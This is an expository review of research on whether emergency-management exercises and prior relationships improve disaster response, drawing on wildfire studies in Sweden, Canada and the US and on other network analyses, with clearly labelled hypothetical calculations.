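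One compromise is to split participants into small groups by level of responsibility, then bring everyone together at the end. Chambers and colleagues recommend that exercises meant to strengthen relationships include discussions both among people who do similar jobs and among people at different levels. A hospital's night manager might meet her counterpart at the ambulance service in the first kind of discussion and the county official who can authorize overtime in the second. The reviewers also advise leaving time for networking, which shorter exercises tended to lack. One group of organizers held a conference after their exercises, where the agencies agreed on a joint plan for improvement. This gave participants a reason to meet again, and probably strengthened their relationships more than another hour of the scenario would have.

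At an oil-spill exercise off southern Norway in 2017, staff from outside organizations gave higher ratings for collaboration, learning and usefulness than staff from the organizations that had planned it. The planners may have already learned a good deal in the preparatory meetings. If so, ratings of the exercise day would not reflect relationships formed during planning, when Auf der Heide thought people made many of their contacts.

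### How quickly ties fade

Two people who get on well at an exercise may have no reason to speak again for years. The best-known research on what happens to such relationships is *Bridge decay* (2002), in which the sociologist Ronald Burt followed the working relationships of bankers in a large financial firm over four years. Nine out of ten bridges, which are ties between people who have no other contacts in common, were gone the next year. Ties among people who share contacts tend to last longer, probably because mutual acquaintances keep bringing them together.

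A fire captain and a water engineer who meet once at a tabletop exercise have a fragile tie, unless they already have friends or colleagues in common, as they may well in a small county. Sending two people from each organization might also help, because a captain who loses touch with the engineer could still hear about him from a colleague. This is an inference from how ties behave in general, and nobody seems to have tested it on exercises.

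Burt's figure probably exaggerates the loss of ties among emergency managers. The bankers named the colleagues with whom they had done substantial business during the year, so a tie disappeared from the data when the business stopped, even though the two bankers still knew each other. An emergency manager who hasn't spoken to a hospital coordinator since last year's exercise may still have her number and remember that she was helpful. That would be enough for a quick phone call, though perhaps not for a risky favour. A six-month or one-year follow-up would show whether unused ties from exercises survive in this weaker form.

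### Staff turnover: an illustrative example

Even a well-remembered relationship is of little use if one of the two people has left their job. The staffing and turnover figures in the following example are assumed.

Suppose 20 organizations each send one person to an exercise, and everyone gets to know everyone else. The 20 people make 190 pairs. Each person has a 20 percent chance of leaving their job each year, independently of the others. The chance that a given person is still there after two years is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that both members of a pair are still there is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 percent, so about 78 of the 190 pairs would remain.

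Suppose an emergency then begins in the middle of the night. If each person works one shift in three, on unrelated rotas, there is a one-in-nine chance that both members of a pair are on duty. On average, about 9 of the original 190 pairs would be on duty together when the first call comes in. Many of the other 69 surviving pairs could still reach each other by phone, and more people would come in as the emergency went on, so the example applies mainly to the first few hours.

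With turnover of 10 percent a year, about 14 pairs would be on duty together after two years, compared with only about 5 at 30 percent. People who leave can still be useful to their old contacts, and a paramedic who becomes a hospital's emergency planner may be more useful than before. However, the assumption that 20 people can all form working relationships in one day is very generous.

Two remedies are to repeat the exercise every year and invite the successors of people who have left, or to have each organization also send a deputy who works a different shift. The table gives the average number of pairs of organizations that would have people on duty who had met at the most recent exercise, assuming the deputies leave at the same rate.

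| Who attends from each organization | Just after the exercise | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| One person and a deputy on another shift | 84 | 54 | 35 |

Adding deputies makes a larger difference than holding the exercise every year. Doubling the number of people from each organization quadruples the number of pairs, because either organization's deputy can stand in. With an annual exercise and no deputies, the number would return to 21 each year and never fall below 14. With an annual exercise and deputies, it would never fall below 54. Annual exercises also let people who stay in their jobs meet several times, which gives them more chance of remembering one another, but the table does not include this effect.

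Including deputies takes extra staff time and also leaves each participant less time to speak. In a four-hour tabletop exercise where one person speaks at a time, 20 participants get an average of 12 minutes each, and 40 get 6. Organizers could put the deputies in separate groups, but then fewer of the pairs in the table would have met. Dausey and colleagues advise limiting the number of participants. Two smaller exercises with different mixes of people may be better than one large one.

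### When the organizations change too

The organizations involved in emergency management also change. In *The Core and Periphery of Emergency Management Networks*, Robinson, Eller and colleagues (2013) studied two American communities that had taken in people fleeing hurricanes: Brazos County in Texas, and the area around Shreveport in Louisiana. They compared the organizations in official emergency plans with those in news reports about evacuations over a decade. They found a stable core of mostly government bodies and a quickly changing outer group of mostly charities, churches, companies and other nongovernmental organizations.

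*The Evolution of Emergency Management Networks* (Robinson, Eller and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, shows that a much larger share of organizations stayed in the county's plan than in news reports. Brazos County's 2004 plan listed 20 offices and organizations, and 15 of them were still in the 2009 plan. Of the roughly 50 organizations in news reports from 2000 to 2005, only about a quarter appeared again in reports from 2006 to 2009. The later reports mentioned several churches, a food bank, a supermarket and a hotel that the earlier ones had not.

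The lists drawn from news coverage and from plans are both unreliable records of who was involved. Journalists wrote about Texas A&M University more than any other organization in Brazos County, probably because it was easy to reach, and some apparent newcomers may have been helping for years without coverage. The plans leave out many private and charitable organizations that took part. They also list "law enforcement" or "public works" without naming anyone, so an entry can stay the same for five years while every person behind it changes. Robinson and colleagues tracked organizations, not individuals, so the stable core they found may have included many personal ties that had broken.

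Organizers who base their invitations on the emergency plan will mostly invite this core. Its members are likely to be involved in the next emergency too, so the effort is worthwhile, but many of them probably deal with one another anyway. The church that opens a shelter next time may never have been to an exercise. A county can't invite every church and hotel, but it could invite an association of churches or hoteliers whose staff know the members and can put the emergency manager in touch with them.

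Real emergencies also change the network. After the 2012 typhoons, organizations in the Korean data moved towards close-knit groups with direct ties, instead of relying on a few central coordinators to connect them. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a way of sharing risk, because partners who all know one another find it easier to build trust and check information. Close-knit ties also tend to last. A disaster may therefore do more than an exercise to create durable relationships, because participants have to depend on one another and then spend months on the recovery. But the Korean study didn't compare the typhoons with an exercise, so it can't show how much more a disaster does.

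Regular contact on ordinary business probably maintains relationships better than an annual exercise. A monthly call about hospital capacity, for example, helps the ambulance service and hospitals notice when someone leaves and introduce the replacement. Even then, responders may not turn to the people they meet regularly in an emergency. In one Swedish county, they did not use their existing coordination forum.

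## Which relationships responders used in real emergencies

The unused Swedish forum was in Västmanland county. It brought together municipalities, government agencies, regional authorities and associations four times a year to discuss working together in a major crisis. In 2014 a forest fire in the county grew far beyond what local crews could handle. "This group did not come together," a local official later told researchers of the forum. People instead found themselves among others from across the county whom they had never met. Some were unsure what the forum should do during a fire.

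The county had also practised setting up a headquarters. But a county official said the county did not have enough staff to work on two fronts, and people did not see the headquarters as a place that solved problems for the municipalities. The official thought its purpose should have been clearer. Organizers spent a lot of time finding people to work there.

They found some of them through personal contacts. Many others offered to help, and most of these had personal connections to the county's staff. Responders therefore used personal relationships rather than the forum, which failed to meet. A researcher who looked only at the forum could have misjudged which relationships mattered or concluded that none did.

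### Two wildfires compared

A team of Swedish and Canadian researchers surveyed people who had coordinated the response to the Västmanland fire and to the 2016 fire at Fort McMurray in Alberta, Canada. Both fires were unprecedented in their countries, which organize emergency response differently. In Sweden, whoever is responsible for an activity in normal times remains responsible for it in a crisis, and no standard structure brings the organizations together. The headquarters for the Västmanland fire formed a few days after the fire began. Alberta uses the Incident Command System and has a permanent operations centre in Edmonton, which brought in staff from every provincial ministry for the Fort McMurray fire.

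After each fire, the researchers gave the managers a list of the other people surveyed. The managers marked whom they had collaborated with during the fire, and whether they had collaborated with those people before it. Collaboration meant regular professional contact for a purpose such as exchanging information or planning together. For each person, the managers could choose no collaboration, a little or a lot.

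The table shows averages per person. The researchers reported the number of ties before the fire, the number used during it, and the percentages that were unused or new. The other figures follow from these.

| Average ties per person | Västmanland, 2014 | Fort McMurray, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Existed before the fire | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Existed before but unused in the fire | 3.2 (46%) | 5.9 (43%) |
| Existed before and used in the fire | 3.7 | 7.8 |
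| New in the fire | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| All ties in use during the fire | 7.0 (46% new) | 9.6 (18% new) |

Rounding causes the small mismatches in the totals. Managers in Västmanland left 46 percent of their old ties unused during the fire, and 46 percent of the ties they used were new. The two percentages match because the average manager had about as many ties during the fire as before it, so the number of new ties roughly equaled the number of unused ones.

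In both fires, managers used a little over half of the ties they already had. The Canadians relied more on old ties because they had twice as many, and they were only slightly more likely to use any particular one. They ended up using only 2.6 more ties per person. The researchers suggest that people can manage only so many close working relationships at once, or need only so many to do the job.

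Managers in both fires were probably more likely to work closely with a given acquaintance than with a given stranger. If so, knowing most of the people there would not fully explain why they used many old ties. In Västmanland, the average manager used 54 percent of old ties and formed 3.2 new ones. If strangers had been just as likely as acquaintances to become close partners, there could have been only about 6 strangers for each manager, and the whole network would have had about 14 people. The same calculation for Fort McMurray gives about 18 people. Both networks were probably larger, since they included people from many organizations.

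Responders who worked with people they already knew may not have chosen them for that reason. Two officials who both handle evacuations will probably have met before a fire, but they would need to work together during it even if they hadn't. The Canadian sample may also have had more prior relationships because it came from a permanent operations centre, while the Swedish headquarters was improvised.

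### What the survey could measure

The researchers counted a tie before the fire if two people had collaborated at all, but counted one during the fire only if they had collaborated a lot. They reasoned that a tie could be useful in a fire even if the two people had not worked together much before it. But this makes old ties look less useful than they were. If an official had called an old contact twice during the fire for a weather forecast and a phone number, she might have marked "a little", and the tie would have counted as unused. The 46 and 43 percent therefore include an unknown number of ties that people used lightly. The same rule leaves out new contacts people worked with only a little, so the true share of new ties could be higher or lower than the table shows.

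Managers also had to remember who they had known before the fire. The researchers argued that giving them a list of names eliminated the risk of forgetting. A list makes it easier to remember someone, but it doesn't show when the two first worked together. After two weeks of long days in the same room, a manager might easily believe they had known a colleague for years. The researchers also treated each reported tie as mutual, although the other person might not have described it as close collaboration.

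The figures exclude people outside the survey. Suppose a manager had met 30 people at exercises, and 5 of them worked in the headquarters during the fire. If she worked closely with 3 of those 5, the survey would show that she used 60 percent of these ties. But she would have used only 10 percent of her contacts from exercises, unless she also phoned some of the other 25, which the survey would not show. An organizer who wants to know how many introductions will prove useful needs the lower figure.

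Like most network studies, the Fort McMurray survey did not record where ties came from. The average manager used 7.8 old ties. A tenth of these could have come from exercises, which is fewer than one per manager, or half could have, which is about four. Officials in Alberta told the researchers that they deliberately built relationships between emergencies. One said they were usually "preparing, practicing or collaborating" when they were not responding. Another described going to other organizations' events and having coffee with people, and believed that even this made a big difference. Exercises were thus only one of the ways they built relationships, and they cost much more than informal meetings.

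The number of ties also depends on when organizations join the response. *Upscaling Collaborative Crisis Management* (Nohrstedt, Baird and colleagues, 2020) describes how responders in both countries had difficulty with this timing. They saw the situation differently and disagreed about whether local resources would be enough, so they also disagreed about when to bring in others. A good contact in an organization that has not yet joined may be reachable by phone, but is unlikely to become a close partner.

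*Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022), a later analysis of responders in Canada and Sweden, found that having more ties did not increase effectiveness. Nowell and Steelman (2025) point out in *The weakness of weak ties* that researchers have rarely tested the common assumption that building relationships before a disaster helps.

### Why shared contacts matter

The researchers then asked why managers used some old ties and not others. If a fire chief works with both a police commander and a hospital coordinator, the commander and the coordinator are more likely to work together too, so pairs of people in a network are not independent. An ordinary regression could compare pairs who used their tie with pairs who did not, but it would treat every pair as independent.

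Exponential random graph models can deal with this. They treat the observed network as one of the many that could have formed among the same people, and estimate which small patterns make a network more likely. One such pattern is a triangle, in which three people all have ties with one another. Another is a star, in which many people have ties with the same person. In simplified form, the probability of a network is proportional to

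exp(*θ*₁*s*₁ + *θ*₂*s*₂ + …)

where each *s* is the number of times a pattern occurs and each *θ* is the weight the model gives it. A positive weight for triangles means that the network has more of them than one would expect from its other features, and a negative weight means it has fewer.

The weights can also be used to calculate how likely a particular tie is. As an invented example, suppose two acquaintances would otherwise have an even chance of working together in a fire, and the weight for triangles is 0.7. If both are working with the same third person, a tie between them would complete a triangle, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), or about 2. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 percent. With two shared contacts, they rise to 4:1, or 80 percent. Some versions of the model give each additional shared contact less weight than the one before.

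For the wildfires, the team used a temporal form of the model with two separate parts. One estimates what led pairs who had worked together before the fire to activate their tie, and the other estimates what led pairs who had not worked together to form a new one. The separation is useful because people may choose among acquaintances for different reasons than among strangers.

In both fires, people were more likely to use a tie from before the fire if the two people had a contact in common. In Västmanland, this was the only factor that clearly explained which ties people used. At Fort McMurray, people were also more likely to use ties within their own organization. Those who spent more than 16 hours a week on crisis management were less likely to use any given tie, probably because they had more ties to choose from. People in leading roles also had more ties, but were no more likely than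 others to use the ones they had.

In both fires, people tended to form new ties with those who already had many ties or held a designated leadership role. In Västmanland, they also tended to choose people from their own organization or people with a similar level of involvement in crisis management. The researchers read this as a sign that Swedish managers were less sure who the others were and saw more risk in working with them.

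This pattern partly supports both sides of the argument about whether strangers can coordinate by role. Managers who needed a new contact often went to the person in charge, which is how the Incident Command System is supposed to work. But at Fort McMurray, managers were less likely to use an old tie if doing so would concentrate even more ties on a few central people. Old relationships apparently let people deal with one another directly, which spread the work more widely instead of adding to the load on those in charge.

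The researchers could not include triangles in their models of new ties because the estimates would not stabilize. Instead, they simulated networks from the fitted models and compared them with the real ones. The real networks had more triangles, by more than three standard deviations in Canada and more than two in Sweden. Shared contacts may have helped strangers connect too, for instance when someone asked a colleague, "Do you know anyone who can get us a bulldozer?" But this indirect evidence is weaker than the evidence about old ties.

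It is less clear why shared contacts matter. A mutual colleague can vouch for someone or bring two people into the same conversation. Three people who have worked together before may also find it less risky to do so again than to try working with somebody new. The simplest alternative explanation is that their work brought them together. Three officials assigned to the same evacuation will form a triangle even if none of them influences the other two. The models accounted for people's organization, experience, role and involvement in crisis management, but not their specific tasks. The researchers cautioned that they had inferred the process from the pattern of relationships and had not observed it.

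Responders in other disasters showed a similar tendency. Researchers who applied exponential random graph models to the response to Hurricane Katrina found that who collaborated depended on both the organizations' characteristics and the pattern of ties around them. In South Korea, Jung and colleagues observed close-knit groups after the 2012 typhoons, and these groups are also made up of triangles.

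If shared contacts do help, organizers should think about whole groups when they decide whom to invite. Suppose a water engineer, a fire captain and a county planner would all work on the same problem in a flood. An exercise that brings all three together creates three ties that support one another. Introducing them in pairs could create the same ties, but it would take three exercises and give the participants less reason to think of themselves as a group. This is an inference from two wildfires, and an organizer could test it fairly cheaply by trying both arrangements.

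### Friendship and joint preparation

Kapucu and Hu (2016), in *Understanding Multiplexity Of Collaborative Emergency Management Networks*, compared three networks among the same organizations: friendship between managers, joint preparation for disasters, and joint response. ("Multiplexity" means that two organizations can have several kinds of relationship at once.) They found that friendship encouraged organizations to prepare together, but that joint preparation, not friendship, influenced which organizations responded together.

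This seems at first to count against the idea that the benefit of exercises comes from personal relationships. If organizations on friendly terms work together in a disaster only when they have also prepared together, then a dinner for fire chiefs and hospital managers would do little good unless it led to joint work.

But friendship could still matter a great deal by leading organizations to prepare together. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of organizations, 40 pairs are friendly. Thirty of the friendly pairs prepare together, compared with 15 of the other 60. When a disaster comes, 60 percent of the pairs that prepared together work together, as do 20 percent of those that did not, whether or not they are friendly. As a result, 20 of the 40 friendly pairs (50 percent) work together, compared with 18 of the other 60 (30 percent). The friendly pairs are more likely to work together because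 more of them prepared, but a researcher who compared only pairs with the same history of preparation would find that friendship made no difference.

As Auf der Heide argued, joint preparation also creates personal contacts, even between people who would never choose to socialize. Kapucu and Hu's finding suggests that liking each other is not enough. It doesn't show whether preparing together helps because of familiarity, the plan, or the agreements that organizations sign in the process.

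Organizations that prepare together may respond together for reasons other than the preparation. A fire department and an ambulance service have to deal with each other in almost any disaster, so they are likely to do both. Kapucu and Hu found that the structure of the emergency management system also affected how these relationships developed. If the system assigns two organizations to the same job, they may do it together whether or not they attended the preparation meetings. The study also compared organizations, so it provides little evidence about the individuals in them.

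Earlier research in Florida suggested that relationships change between preparation and response. In *Designing, Managing, And Sustaining Functionally Collaborative Emergency Management Networks*, Kapucu and Garayev (2013) analyzed 118 survey responses from four metropolitan regions and found that the networks of friendship and advice had different patterns in the two phases. An organization's friends and advisers during planning are therefore an imperfect guide to whom it will turn to in a hurricane. Budget, number of full-time staff and sector made no significant difference to how well an organization maintained its relationships over time, which is mildly encouraging for small charities.

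Hu, Sadiq and Kapucu (2022), in *Multiplexity in Conceptualizing Network Effectiveness in Emergency Management*, argue that anyone judging how well a disaster network works should measure the different kinds of relationship and how they affect one another. They see both joint preparation and informal relations as possible ways to close the gap between plans and practice. To measure these relationships, a survey would need to ask separately whom people like, whom they ask for advice, whom they have exercised with and whom they worked with in the disaster, because a single question about "collaboration" would mix these together.

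### Whom responders expected to turn to

Surveying people before an emergency avoids relying only on what they remember afterward. Faas and colleagues studied who connected local organizations in the American Northwest with incident management teams, the specialists who arrive from elsewhere to run the response to a large fire. They surveyed local leaders in the autumn and winter before the 2013 fire season, then surveyed responders after 21 large fires.

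Before the season, 45 percent of respondents named someone from their own type of agency as a go-between they would trust to help them work with the management team. A fire chief, for example, might name another firefighter. After the fires, only 3 percent said that someone from their own type of agency had helped them in this way. Firefighters' share of the nominations fell from 40 percent to less than 10 percent, while the share for local staff of federal land agencies, such as the Forest Service, rose from 13 to 34 percent. Another 34 percent of the nominations after the fires went to members of the management teams themselves, so many people had not used a go-between at all.

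Such a large change suggests that people are poor at predicting whom they will rely on. Firefighters were probably busy with the fire. Faas and colleagues also point out that many fires start in the forest, so the Forest Service is involved before the county's emergency managers. An exercise that begins with everyone already seated around a table would not reproduce this order.

The fall from 45 to 3 percent probably exaggerates how much people changed their minds, because the two surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents. The first asked who could best explain the community to an outside team, and the second asked who had helped the respondent understand how to work with the team. A fire chief might trust a fellow firefighter to describe the town's roads and politics but learn how the team worked from a forest ranger. Municipal governments also made 69 of the 244 nominations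 before the season, but only 3 of the 117 nominations of go-betweens afterwards.

It also doesn't show that responders abandoned people they knew. Respondents gave a personal name in 53 percent of the nominations before the fires, which suggests some acquaintance, but the comparison with what happened later was by type of agency. If a fire chief turned to a forest ranger he had known for 15 years, that would count as reaching outside his own type of agency, even though he was using an old relationship. A better comparison would track named individuals and include how long each pair had known each other.

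Researchers who survey responders before an emergency have to cover a wide area because nobody knows where it will happen. Faas and colleagues contacted 1,801 people in 109 counties before the season, but their comparison of the two surveys used only 159 respondents in 19 counties. *Methodological considerations in pre- and post-emergency network identification and data collection* (Faas, Velez and colleagues, 2019) presents lessons from this fieldwork for other researchers.

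### The Boston Marathon bombings

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish of the Boston Marathon killed three people and wounded 264. Hu, Knox and Kapucu (2014) studied the response in *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001* to see how American emergency management had changed since the 9/11 attacks. They reconstructed the response network from articles in the *New York Times* and the *Boston Herald*, situation reports and agencies' later reviews, and compared it with the network in the city's emergency plan.

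They attributed the timely response to long-term planning, an integrated communication system, and the many times organizations had already worked together through plans, training and exercises. Unlike the wildfire survey, this explanation explicitly includes exercises, but it combines them with all of Boston's other preparations. Those were extensive, and Boston was one of only four American cities with an accredited plan for all types of emergency.

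Documents also seldom record personal relationships. A newspaper may report that the police worked with the FBI, but it will seldom mention that a police captain already had an agent's mobile number. The marathon also takes place every year, so agencies that had handled the crowds, road closures and exhausted runners together would have known one another even without exercises. Some of the agencies that responded probably had no part in the race, and comparing how they worked with the others might have shown whether exercises added anything to that annual experience.

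## Whether responders who knew each other worked together better

The most direct evidence comes from three wildfires in the western United States, where Nowell and Steelman studied who communicated with whom and how well. All three fires started on Forest Service land and burned in areas where houses and forest meet. The responders included elite incident management teams, local Forest Service leaders and other agencies.

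### Familiarity and shared roles

Nowell and Steelman compared pairs of responders by familiarity and by whether the two belonged to the same kind of organization, such as a local government, or had the same function, such as managing the fire or running utilities.

People who knew each other better before the fire communicated more often during it and reported fewer problems. Familiarity had a stronger effect on how often they communicated than a shared affiliation or function did. Pairs who knew each other and had similar roles had the fewest problems. Strangers with similar roles had the worst communication, with more trouble than strangers with different roles.

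| | Knew each other before | Did not know each other |
|---|---|---|
| Similar roles | Fewest problems | Most problems |
| Different roles | In between | In between |

Nowell and Steelman's results may arise because responders in the same profession wrongly assume that they understand each other. Suppose a local fire chief and an operations chief from another state agree by radio to "hold the road". The local chief means that the fire must not cross it, while the visitor means that it must stay open for evacuation. Neither asks what the other means, because both have fought fires for 20 years. Either of them would probably have explained the phrase to the manager of the electricity company.

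Strangers with similar roles did no better than strangers with different ones, which counts against relying on standard roles alone. The gap between acquaintances and strangers was also widest among people with similar roles, so familiarity doesn't seem to help mainly by making up for a lack of common roles.

All the teams at these fires used the Incident Command System, so the result doesn't show that the system made communication worse. Strangers might have had even more trouble without a common structure. The system also mostly connects people with different jobs. For example, a logistics chief needs to know what an operations chief does, but doesn't need to have the same job.

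Other reasons could explain why strangers with similar roles had the most trouble. Their work overlaps, so they have more to disagree about. A local fire chief may resent an outsider who takes charge of the fire, while the electricity manager only wants to know which lines to switch off. People may also judge strangers from their own profession more harshly because they expect more of them.

One remedy is for responders to get to know each other before the fire season. Another is for strangers to spell out what they mean, even when their jobs are similar. For example, the visiting operations chief could repeat the agreement in his own words: "So I keep the road open for cars until six." This takes almost no time or effort, and instructors can teach it to people who won't meet until an emergency.

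Knowing each other can also make responders work together less well if their history is bad. *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, by Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey, draws on interviews with 24 fire managers who had 646 years of experience between them. The managers described turf battles and a history of bad relations as among the hardest situations to handle, though they met them less often than other problems. The average benefit of familiarity therefore probably combines many helpful relationships with a few harmful ones, and an exercise that ends in a quarrel could add to the harmful ones.

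### Working on the same task

Managers at the Fort McMurray and Västmanland fires rated how well they and their immediate collaborators had made contact with the people they needed, agreed on goals, shared information and coordinated their work. The Canadians, who had about twice as many ties from before the fire as the Swedes, gave higher ratings on all four. The researchers suggested that the Canadians had more time for the work because they spent less time forming new relationships. But the Canadians also had a permanent operations centre and a standard command structure, and either could explain the difference. People in the two countries may also use rating scales differently.

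Two of the researchers had already published an article in 2016 on how the Västmanland network formed and performed. Bodin and Nohrstedt (2022) corrected it in *Corrigendum to “Formation and performance of collaborative disaster management networks”*, so anyone who uses the 2016 results should check them against the correction.

Unlike the models of who used old ties, the analysis of both fires in *Choose your collaborators wisely* compared individuals within the networks and took their tasks into account. How a person's ties matched the tasks mattered, not the number of ties.

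In a hypothetical fire, a police officer and a bus planner are both working on evacuating a town, and a charity worker is opening shelters. The two tasks depend on each other because the buses have to go where there are free beds. A diagram of this response would have a dot for each person and each task. It would have a line between a person and any task they work on, between two people who collaborate, and between two tasks that depend on each other.

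If the police officer and the bus planner collaborate, they form a triangle with the evacuation. If the bus planner also takes on the shelters, the planner forms a triangle with the two tasks. The researchers found that both patterns were associated with greater effectiveness. By collaborating, the officer and the planner can avoid sending buses down a road that the police have closed. When the planner handles both tasks, one person knows about both the buses and the shelter beds.

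Suppose the bus planner spends the morning talking to the finance officer, the press officer, the weather forecaster and the helicopter crew, but not to the police officer. The planner has four ties, but none to anyone else working on the evacuation. A planner who talked only to the police officer would have fewer ties but would probably get more people out of town.

In *Joining forces*, an article for general readers about the two fires, Baird (2023) warns that more collaboration can even reduce effectiveness. People tend to turn to supervisors, colleagues and friends of friends, who may not be the people they need in an emergency. Baird recommends building relationships beforehand among people who will work on the same or connected tasks. In an exercise, this would mean seating the police officer next to the bus planner, even if both would rather sit with their own colleagues.

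The findings about triangles had an exception. When the chain of command was unclear, or people lacked recent experience of disasters or earlier working relationships, effectiveness increased only if several people collaborated across several connected tasks. At the invented fire, the police officer and the bus planner might have to run both the evacuation and the shelters with the charity worker, rather than just work together on the evacuation.

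This is some evidence that earlier relationships help, because people who have them may be able to manage with a simpler arrangement. But their effect is hard to separate from the effects of clear command and experience. Comparing the two fires doesn't help, because Fort McMurray had both more of these relationships and a clearer command structure.

### The network that commanders wanted

Researchers can also learn which relationships matter by asking people who have managed many disasters. Nowell and three colleagues (2018) surveyed 25 incident commanders and deputies at a national workshop in 2012. All of them held the highest American qualification, which typically takes 25 to 30 years to reach. Fewer than 20 teams in the country were qualified at this level, and they handled only the most severe fires.

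Each commander received a grid with the same roles, including the sheriff, the Red Cross and the members of the incident management team, listed down the side and across the top. The commanders marked who should communicate actively with whom for a wildfire response to be effective. The researchers kept a tie between two roles only if at least 75 percent of the commanders (19 of 25) had marked it. They checked the resulting network by showing it to commanders at a workshop the following year.

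The commanders wanted each role to talk to only some of the others. The final network had 14 percent of the possible ties. Roles had an average of 5.5 ties, but the incident commander had 22. Ten roles formed a closely connected core, and most of the others formed looser groups based on their work, such as local government or public information. Journalists, for example, were connected to the rest only through two public information officers.

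This fits the finding that the number of ties a person has is a poor measure of how well placed they are in the network. An exercise that introduced every participant to every other would create many ties that the commanders did not consider critical. It would do better to focus on people within each group and on those who link the groups. The county sheriff, for example, was an important link between groups despite being outside the core.

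Members of the incident management team held eight of the ten core roles, and they presumably know one another from training and earlier fires. The local National Forest's supervisor and fire management officer held the other two. The most uncertain relationships are therefore likely to be between the visiting team and local people. The team's liaison officer is supposed to connect them, but is usually an outsider with few local relationships and no authority over evacuation or shelters. The researchers proposed that a response led by an outside team will be more effective if its core includes local people.

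These relationships are difficult to build in a local exercise because nobody knows which team will come in a real emergency. A county might do better to make sure that the sheriff and the forest supervisor know each other, since the supervisor will work closely with whichever team arrives.

Documents can also partly make up for a visiting commander's lack of local contacts. After the fires of 2013, the management teams said that local agencies most needed to improve their maps of what was at risk, their contact details for local partners and their information on where people lived. According to Nowell and colleagues, about one in five Forest Service districts had no packet of local information ready for an incoming team.

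The network shows what commanders believe works, and nobody had tested it against real fires when it was published. The commanders put their own role at the centre, and county emergency managers might have drawn a different network. Some roles have no ties because the commanders could not agree on how to connect them, not because they thought those people were unimportant. Agreement among 18 commanders was not enough for a tie to be included.

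### Who rates the response

The evidence from the fires is all weakened by the fact that responders judged their own work or that of people they worked with. Nowell and Steelman counted communication as problematic if responders said it was. *Choose your collaborators wisely* used questionnaires in which people assessed how effectively they had handled their own tasks.

People's ratings of a response depend on their role in it. In the survey after the 21 large fires of 2013, Nowell and colleagues received answers from 511 of 885 people. The incident management teams rated the overall response higher than did the counties and the agencies whose land was burning. Surveying only the teams would have made the same fires look better managed.

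Responders at the same fire also disagreed widely about how well the network performed. The researchers used a statistical model that separates differences between fires from differences between people at one fire, and found so much disagreement within fires that they questioned whether a network has a single level of performance. A commander whose crews saved a street of houses and a charity worker who ran out of blankets may give different accounts of the response that are both accurate.

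People who rated one part of a response poorly, such as firefighting or cooperation between agencies, tended to rate other parts lower too. Nowell and colleagues concluded that a failure in one part of the network can affect the rest. That may be true, since a badly timed road closure can ruin an evacuation. But the pattern may also arise because someone who has had a bitter argument rates everything lower, including parts of the response they never saw.

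The ratings were highest for firefighting, cooperation between agencies and public information. They were lowest for sharing costs, evacuating and returning residents, and running shelters. The researchers noted that responders did better where the Incident Command System was commonly used and the teams had formal control. This gives some support to standard roles, although firefighting is also what these teams practise most.

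Self-ratings are a particular problem when the question is whether familiarity helps. A forest ranger who gets a late message from an old friend may assume the friend was busy, but complain about the same delay from a stranger. The ranger would then rate the friend's communication higher even if it was no faster. People may also give generous ratings to protect a relationship they will need next year. Similarly, Parker and colleagues note that when a crisis response is judged by whether the participants achieved their shared goals, the participants can put up "smoke screens" afterwards to make themselves look good.

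Recordings would be less open to this problem, because a delay can be timed the same way whether or not the two people like each other. Researchers have already used radio transcripts to study who communicated with whom in the response to the World Trade Center attack. At a wildfire, they could count how often someone had to repeat a message and time how long requests took to get an answer, then compare acquaintances with strangers. The recordings would miss private phone calls, which friends may be more likely to use.

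### Competent people may be better known

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether familiarity causes better communication, because good communicators are likely to become well known. If a coordinator answers the phone, remembers what people need and gives clear instructions, other agencies will tend to invite her to join committees and exercises. When a fire comes, the people who know her will have fewer problems with her than with most strangers, but people who don't know her might have just as few.

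Suppose a fire chief has to work with 10 good communicators and 10 poor ones. He has trouble with 10 percent of the good ones and 50 percent of the poor ones, whether or not he knows them. He knows 8 of the good communicators and 2 of the poor ones. On average, he will have trouble with 1.8 of his 10 acquaintances and 4.2 of the 10 strangers. Familiarity would appear to cut problems by more than half, even though it had no effect.

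Competence might also explain why strangers with similar roles did worst. An experienced fire chief probably knows most of the good fire chiefs in the area, so a chief he has never met may be new to the job or may have avoided joint work. He can infer much less from not having met an electricity manager, because he knows few electricity managers of any kind. Strangers from his own profession could therefore be less capable, on average, than strangers from other professions. If so, this would produce the same pattern as false assumptions would.

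Researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of competence by comparing several colleagues' experiences of working with the same person. Suppose ten people dealt with the coordinator during a fire, and five of them already knew her. Her competence was the same for all ten, so if those five had fewer problems with her, familiarity would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would still need to check that the five weren't asking her for easier things and weren't simply better communicators.

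None of these studies measured whether familiarity saved lives or property. Fewer misunderstandings should help, but some misunderstandings have no consequences, and responders who communicate well can still carry out a bad plan. The Fort McMurray fire forced 88,000 people to leave and destroyed 2,400 buildings. Nobody knows how many buildings would have burned if the managers had all been strangers, because the wind, the dryness of the forest and the number of crews also affected the outcome.

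Comparing many disasters could help, but Nowell and colleagues point out that researchers would need a large number of networks and disasters because so many other things affect performance. That was one reason they asked commanders to describe an effective network instead. It would be easier to start with results closer to the communication, such as the time between an evacuation order and the arrival of the first bus. If buses came sooner where the police officer and the bus planner already knew each other, and the fires and numbers of vehicles were similar in size, that would be much better evidence than either person's opinion of how well they had worked together.

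## How far real responses matched the written plans

People who believe that relationships help more than plans often point out that responders seldom do what the plan says, as Auf der Heide reported of most mass-casualty disasters. Network researchers have since studied this gap by mapping the prescribed network from the written plan and the response network from surveys or records, then measuring how much the two overlap.

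### Who leads on paper and in practice

In *When Practice Matters More Than Government Plans* (2006), Sang Ok Choi and Ralph Brower compared three versions of the same local network by identifying the leading organization in each. The leader is the lead agency named in the plan in the official version, the organization that participants consider most influential in the perceived version, and the organization at the centre of everyday contact in the actual version. Choi and Brower sorted networks into four types according to how closely these versions matched.

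For *Improving the Effectiveness of Local Emergency Management Networks*, Choi applied the method to Los Angeles in May and June 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic. Of the 32 organizations in the emergency network, 26 answered. Their directors or managers said which organizations had the most influence in dealing with the outbreak and which ones they worked with directly. Choi then counted how many others named each organization, so that none could exaggerate its own importance.

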